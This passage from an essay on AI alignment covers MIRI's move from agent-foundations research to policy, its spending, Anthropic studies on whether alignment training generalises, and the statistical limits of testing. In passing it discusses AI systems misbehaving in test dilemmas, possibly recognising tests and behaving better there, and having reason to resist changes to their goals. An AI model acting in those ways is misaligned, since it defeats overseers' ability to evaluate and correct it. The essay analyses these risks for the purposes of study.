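Ngo has since adopted something close to the view he criticised, and thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics more like physics. His change of mind doesn't weaken his original argument. The antibiotics example suggests a middle position, in which a rough theory of agents might help people foresee whole classes of failure without being exact enough to steer any particular machine.

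### Why the institute changed course

In 2017 the institute shifted most of its effort from agent foundations to a more engineering-heavy programme, most of which it kept private. The aim was to find a way to build AI that people could align from the start, without relying on gradient descent. In the 2020 update Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He could not tell whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. His judgement did not cover logical induction or *Embedded Agency*, and the institute kept supporting that work on a smaller scale.

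Three years later, the institute stopped treating technical research as its main hope. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of the institute's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such research would produce significant results soon enough.

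Lisa, a colleague at the institute, disagreed in a footnote to the 2024 strategy update. She argued that research was still the institute's greater strength, and that it should use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory for regulators. A reader who commented on the update thought the pessimism premature, estimating that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. That is a fair reason not to call the problem insoluble, but not a reason to expect a similar breakthrough within nine years.

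The work cost little by the standards of AI. At the start of 2020, the research team was about to reach 20 people. From 2019 to 2024, the institute spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year (MIRI, 2025), or between $35 million and $44 million in total, on all its activities, not only theory. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, mostly on public communication and policy, while continuing a small amount of alignment research in-house. Money is no longer the main constraint. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled the institute's reserves.

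The institute concluded that developers should stop, because an understanding of what they were building would come too late. It did not conclude that they could safely go ahead without that understanding. Its experience is therefore good evidence that a theory of agents is hard to find, but no evidence that AI can be safe without one.

### Alignment by training and testing

AI companies instead train a model to behave well, test it, and change the training when it misbehaves. This can succeed only if good behaviour carries over to situations that nobody tested, and the evidence on that is mixed.

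Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported an encouraging result with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Practice on cases resembling the test helped less, because it improved the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

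In December 2026 Jack Lindsey gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true because some kinds of training transfer and others don't, as Xi and colleagues found when they trained agents in online shops and grid worlds. Experiments can show which kinds transfer after the training is done. To know beforehand, developers would need to understand why advising people changed how a model acted but practising the test did not.

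### Which theory safety needs

Nguyen argues that understanding matters more for alignment than for capability. Developers can make a system more capable by improving a score, but alignment also concerns what a system must never do. Someone has to decide which acts to forbid, and he expects this to turn the dilemmas of moral philosophy into practical questions. Developers then have to find out whether the system has adopted the intended goal or only behaves as if it had under training conditions. He adds that as powerful models get cheaper, malicious people will be able to optimise them for harm just as easily. This last point supports his case less, since a better theory might help those people too.

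Arithmetic supports his point about the limits of testing. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A billion uses could still include 300,000 failures. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the uses, and according to Nguyen, there is no dependable general way to tell when an input falls outside the conditions a network was trained for. The estimate would be meaningless if the system recognised tests and behaved better in them.

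Testing is still more useful than Nguyen's contrast might suggest. Without it, Kutasov and colleagues would not have discovered that advice-giving transferred. And even without a full account of a system's goals, developers can limit the damage it could do, for example by restricting its access to other computers. But ruling out a rare catastrophe requires an argument that also covers untested cases.

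Whether that argument calls for a theory of intelligence depends on what the argument has to establish. Some dangers would come from an agent having any goal at all. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist people who try to change that goal, which Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem. A theory of agents could show when that reason disappears, but not which goal, if any, a particular network has acquired, because that depends on the network's data, training and weights. Legg and Hutter's measure cannot identify the goal either, because it ignores how an agent works.

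For the systems that companies now build, the larger gap is therefore in the theory of trained networks. Nguyen points to partial progress, including the mathematics of very wide networks and *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to trace a network's behaviour to the parts inside it that produce it. Engineers can also prove that some networks stay within set limits, but so far this is hard to do for large modern designs and generally works only where somebody can state exactly what counts as correct. It is easy to state that an output must change by less than 1 per cent, but hard to state exactly what it means for a system not to deceive its user. The institute's kind of work could still be useful for defining such properties precisely enough to be proved.

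Theorists are still working on both sides of the problem. Meulemans and colleagues' 2025 theory directly addresses Emmy's difficulty, but it relies on an oracle that nobody can build. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as a formal guide to superintelligence, though their main subject is how such systems might arise and what could slow them down. For trained networks, the best results in Simon and colleagues' 2026 case for learning mechanics concern how training proceeds and how low the error will fall, which are much easier to predict than what a network will do when nobody is testing it.
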